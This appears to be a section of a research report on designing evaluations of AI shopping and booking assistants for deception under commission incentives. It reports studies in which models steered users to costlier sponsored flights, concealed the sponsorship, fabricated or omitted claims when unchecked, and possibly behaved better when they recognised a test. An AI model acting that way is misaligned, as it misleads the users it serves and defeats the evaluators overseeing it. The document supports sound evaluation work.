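However, asking people about their beliefs can change the behaviour being studied. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after each answer, people without AI declined only 17% of questions, compared with 36% and 44% in two earlier experiments without the rating. The researchers suspected that the rating encouraged guessing, and after they dropped it the figure rose to 32%. One remedy is to ask only some participants about their beliefs and check that the rest choose the same way.

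A bigger risk is asking about the wrong facts. If the assistant truthfully praises a phone's battery and doesn't mention its broken camera, a question about the battery will show that the buyer's beliefs became more accurate. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called belief misalignment, which compares a listener's beliefs with the truth on every feature that matters to the listener. It would therefore detect a buyer's false belief about the camera. The paper uses a language model as the listener, but a shop test could use real people. An evaluator could list the facts an expert buyer would want and ask the participants about each one.

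### Does the message change when the reward does?

An evaluator can test whether a sender's gain explains the sender's claims by changing only what the sender earns. For the shopping assistant, the evaluator would give the same model the same description of a blender, with and without a commission. If the model calls a poor blender good only when there is a commission, the commission explains the false claim. The answer without a commission can also stand in for the model's "belief" in the definition from *AI Deception*.

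Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran a test of this kind on 23 models. Each model acted as a booking assistant choosing between two flights, one nearly twice as expensive and sold by an airline that sponsored the site. The instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not order it to. The researchers picked the sponsors at random each time, so a preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

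In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the commission (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The number α measures a general leaning towards sponsors, β the weight a model gives to the user's money, and γ the weight it gives to the company's. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission, perhaps partly because some already recommended the sponsor almost as often as they could.

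A model may favour sponsors because the operator asked it to, without weighing how much the operator earns. An evaluator who compared only a small commission with a large one might then find no difference and wrongly conclude that commissions don't influence the model. A better test would also include trials with no commission and trials in which the commission moves to the rival product. A model that switches its recommendation when the commission moves is clearly responding to it.

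Games allow a cleaner version of this test. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave each model the same 200 numbers at five levels of bias, including zero. Every model reported the numbers exactly when the bias was zero, so the incentive explains why they exaggerated in the other cases. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games, varied the payoffs, and counted how often a model's message misreported the move it had chosen. Testers don't have to infer what the model believes in such a game, because its move is on record.

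The test can also miss real bias if a model doesn't understand the incentive. To check for this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked models separately what each player wanted. The models that reason before answering got both answers right in 41 of 45 checks, and the others in 39 of 60. More seriously, if rewards in training have already taught a model to push products, it may push them whether or not the instructions mention a commission, and the test will find no change. Only a developer can rule this out, by training copies of the model on different rewards and comparing what they recommend.

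Errors in the software that scores the messages can be larger than the effects under study. *Just Ask for a Table* rebuilt the flight test from its written description and used a language model to judge the answers. The judge's output limit was so short that it was cut off before reaching a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of the expected 65% or so. The judge also read the models' private reasoning and took the word "sponsoring" there as evidence that the models had told users about the sponsorship, so the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%. The main findings held up once these faults were fixed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' software also misread GPT-5.5's precise messages as nearly uninformative. They found the error by checking the messages directly, which any evaluator should do before trusting a score.

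### Would it lie if nobody checked?

To test the cost of cheating, the evaluator varies the chance that someone checks a claim. With a fine of five commissions, a false recommendation is worth +0.5 commissions to the shopping assistant when *p*, the chance of getting caught, is 0.1, and −0.5 when *p* is 0.3. A model that is honest only to avoid the fine should make many false recommendations in the first case and few in the second. The best result is for a model to make none even when *p* is 0, because then something other than the fine keeps it honest.

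*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) reports a test close to this one, using two language models as sender and receiver. The sender described a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, and had an incentive to make some of its features look good. The receiver could check a few claims before estimating the truth, and the sender lost points if a check exposed a lie. Without checks, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth of anything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped fabricating but left more out.

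An evaluator who counted only false statements would have recorded that last change as a success. Evaluators should also count omissions and measure how accurate the receiver's final beliefs are. In this experiment, those beliefs were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none, so checking helped on balance.

Mahmud and colleagues tried these changes on one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed the checks, they also removed a small charge for each claim, which could explain some of the extra claims. A stricter test would vary only *p* and use people as receivers. The evaluator would also have to convince the model that some claims go unchecked. A model that suspects it is in an experiment has good reason to doubt this, because the evaluator reads every message.

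### Does the influence survive disclosure and experience?

The quickest test of stability is to tell people the sender's policy and see whether they still follow its advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's effect on opinions by showing people its instructions. They gave the chatbot no record of what each person had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments. The estimated effect of disclosure was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues.

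To test whether disclosure improves people's judgement or only makes them suspicious, an evaluator could use two advisers, one honest and one that recommends everything, and tell half of each adviser's users its policy. Users of the honest adviser should keep buying what it recommends, and users of the other should stop. If both groups cut back equally, the disclosure has only made people warier. At *x* = 1/3, users who stopped buying after learning the policy would each give up an average of 2 per session, so a large fall in persuasion would not be a good result.

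Alternatively, evaluators can let people learn from experience, as Jones and colleagues did over repeated rounds. In one experiment, they gave some people only a hint that named an answer. Conversation persuaded people much more than the hint did, but a good record didn't increase the influence of conversation significantly more than it increased the influence of the hint. This suggests people were mainly tracking how often the source had been right. Evaluators could add a hint-only group to measure how much of an assistant's influence comes from the way it talks.

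Four rounds are enough to expose an adviser that is always wrong, but too few to expose one that is moderately dishonest. The shopping assistant's user needed about 16 purchases before she seriously doubted an adviser with *x* = 1/3. The 160 rounds in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* would be ample. Evaluators should run the rounds both with and without feedback, since grocery shoppers soon get feedback and pension customers rarely do.

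### A scorecard for the paid adviser

The table applies these measures to the shopping assistant for users who buy whatever it recommends, assuming that nobody checks its claims and that without a commission it would recommend only good products.

| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1/3 | *x* = 2/3 | *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User's payoff (no advice gives 0, honest advice 4)** | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Assistant's income** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
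| **Share of recommendations that are false** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| **Average squared error if the user fully believes it (0.24 without advice)** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **False recommendations per 100 sessions that stop when the commission does** | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Would a user who knew *x* still buy?** | Yes | Yes | Indifferent | No |
| **Assistant's gain from a false recommendation** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

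The criteria conflict most at *x* = 1/3. A company could truthfully report that its users make money, that their beliefs are more accurate on average than they would be without advice, and that they would keep buying if they knew everything. A critic could reply, also truthfully, that a third of the recommendations are false, that users get half of what honest advice would give them, and that the false recommendations stop when the commission is removed. An evaluator who publishes only a pass or a fail in effect takes a side, so she should publish the figures.

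Tests based on payoff and accuracy can also give different results. A trusting user's beliefs become less accurate than they were without advice once *x* passes 0.4, but she doesn't lose money until it passes 2/3. At *x* = 0.5, for example, she gains 1 per session while her average squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.30. Her overconfidence doesn't change her decision, because she would buy whether she was 60% sure the product was good or certain. It could still hurt her in other ways, for instance if it led her to turn down a cheap warranty.

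The honest assistant at *x* = 0 does well on every row except the last, which is a reason to keep testing it after each update.

### When there is no right answer

Many questions people ask an AI have no answer that an evaluator could mark as right or wrong. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered people in a £97 lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some decided alone. Neither kind of advice changed what people decided. If the AI had raised donations by £20, an evaluator couldn't have known from that figure alone whether the donors were better or worse off.

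Such a decision still depends partly on facts. An evaluator could test whether people ended up with a more accurate idea of what a donation buys. She could also reveal the adviser's instructions and ask people to decide again, as Salvi and colleagues did with their Kindle books. A changed decision suggests that the first one depended on something the adviser had hidden, but an unchanged decision isn't necessarily right, since people like to be consistent.

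The changed-incentive test works best here because it doesn't require knowing how favourable a response should be. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) scored how favourably AI models responded to news stories about controversies at AI companies, including the company that made each model. If one company's models respond more favourably to stories about that company than to stories about its rivals, and other companies' models show no such difference on the same stories, loyalty is a likely explanation. The study found this pattern in some systems but not in others. The comparison with other companies' models matters because one company's scandals may be less serious than another's.

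### Simulated users and real harm

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a language model play the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) checked how well four models could predict how real people's beliefs shifted in conversations with an AI. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for about 14% to 21% of the variation. The models' errors were also consistently biased in particular directions, and adding more simulated users doesn't remove such errors.

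Simulated users are good enough for finding out what a model says, because the evaluator can read its messages directly, but they are much less reliable for measuring how those messages affect people. A sensible compromise is to use simulated users to search for conversations in which a model's claims look suspicious, and then test those claims on people.

Testing on people might harm them. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* says that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions, screened out people at risk of distress, and explained the best option in each scenario afterwards. But people may be more careless when nothing is at stake. In the film experiments, stakes of only 10 cents made people consult the AI less often and raised the share of right answers among those with access to it from 10%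 to 17%. Unpaid experiments may therefore exaggerate how easily an AI misleads people.

A fair compromise is to give participants a small sum at the start and let them lose only that. This works for shopping and quizzes. Evaluators shouldn't use it to test whether a chatbot can persuade people not to take their medicine. For questions like that, they may have to rely on the model's output or on records of past harm.

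### Tests that the model recognises, and effects that come later

A model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. *AI Deception* lists gaps in supervision among the conditions that trigger deceptive behaviour, so good conduct in an obvious test may not carry over to a shop where nobody is monitoring the model. The changed-incentive test is especially vulnerable to this problem because an instruction that announces a 20% commission looks like part of an ethics test.

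Evaluators can make the test less obvious by copying a real shop's instructions in full and burying the commission in a table of product data, where a real shop might keep it. They could also replay questions that customers have already asked. The operator can also switch commissions off for a random sample of live conversations, which avoids staging anything. The model may still classify any of these conversations as a test. If it makes fewer false recommendations when it does, the measured rate will be too low, so a high rate is stronger evidence than a low one.

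Delay is harder to deal with. A blender that burns out after a year looks like a good purchase on the day of the experiment. The evaluator could instead test the model on old cases with known outcomes, such as laptops sold five years ago with repair records. She would have to disguise the brands, because the model's training data may include reports of the failures. Then she could pay participants according to what happened to the laptops, without waiting five years.

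Old cases can't show how advice changes a person over time. Someone who consults an assistant every day might become a worse judge of products, or come to want things she otherwise wouldn't. To study that, researchers would have to follow people for months, with some assigned at random to a different assistant. The company might well replace the model before the study ended.

### Which tests are ready?

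The table lists the tests from most to least ready for use.

| | Published versions | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed incentive** | Wu and colleagues' flights; Hasani Balyani and colleagues' number game | Moving the commission to the rival product; training copies on different rewards |
| **Accuracy of beliefs** | Paid belief reports in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*; confidence ratings in Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions | Scoring beliefs about everything an expert buyer would want to know |
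| **Receiver's payoff** | Marcoccia and colleagues (no advice or wrong advice); Sabour and colleagues (helpful or manipulative advice) | No advice, honest advice and the model's own freely chosen advice in one experiment |
| **Stability** | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure; Jones and colleagues' repeated rounds | Disclosing the policies of an honest and a dishonest adviser |
| **Cost of cheating** | Mahmud and colleagues' pair of models | Varying only the chance of a check, with people as receivers |

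The changed-incentive test comes first because it is cheap, needs no human participants and works on contested questions. A second team has repeated the flight version with mostly different models. The test is also sensitive. With *x* = 0.05, an evaluator who tried 100 poor products would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one false recommendation, while the payoff test would need thousands of participants to detect an effect. However, the changed-incentive test shows only that money changes the model's output. A model's answers might include a sponsor's flight more often and still leave every user well informed.

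Measuring beliefs requires human participants and known facts, but researchers who already run persuasion experiments could do it by adding a few questions. The receiver's payoff matters more to users than any other measure here. It ranks third only because measuring it requires larger groups, an honest adviser for comparison and sometimes a long wait. Developers should be willing to measure it anyway for advice about money or health, where mistakes are serious.

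Researchers have tested stability in realistic conversations, but they don't yet know how to interpret the results. A drop in influence can mean either that people saw through bad advice or that they became suspicious of all advice. The last criterion, the cost of cheating, has so far been tested only with models as the receivers, and the result depends as much on who checks the recommendations as on the model making them. This criterion may be more useful to a regulator deciding how many of an assistant's recommendations to inspect.
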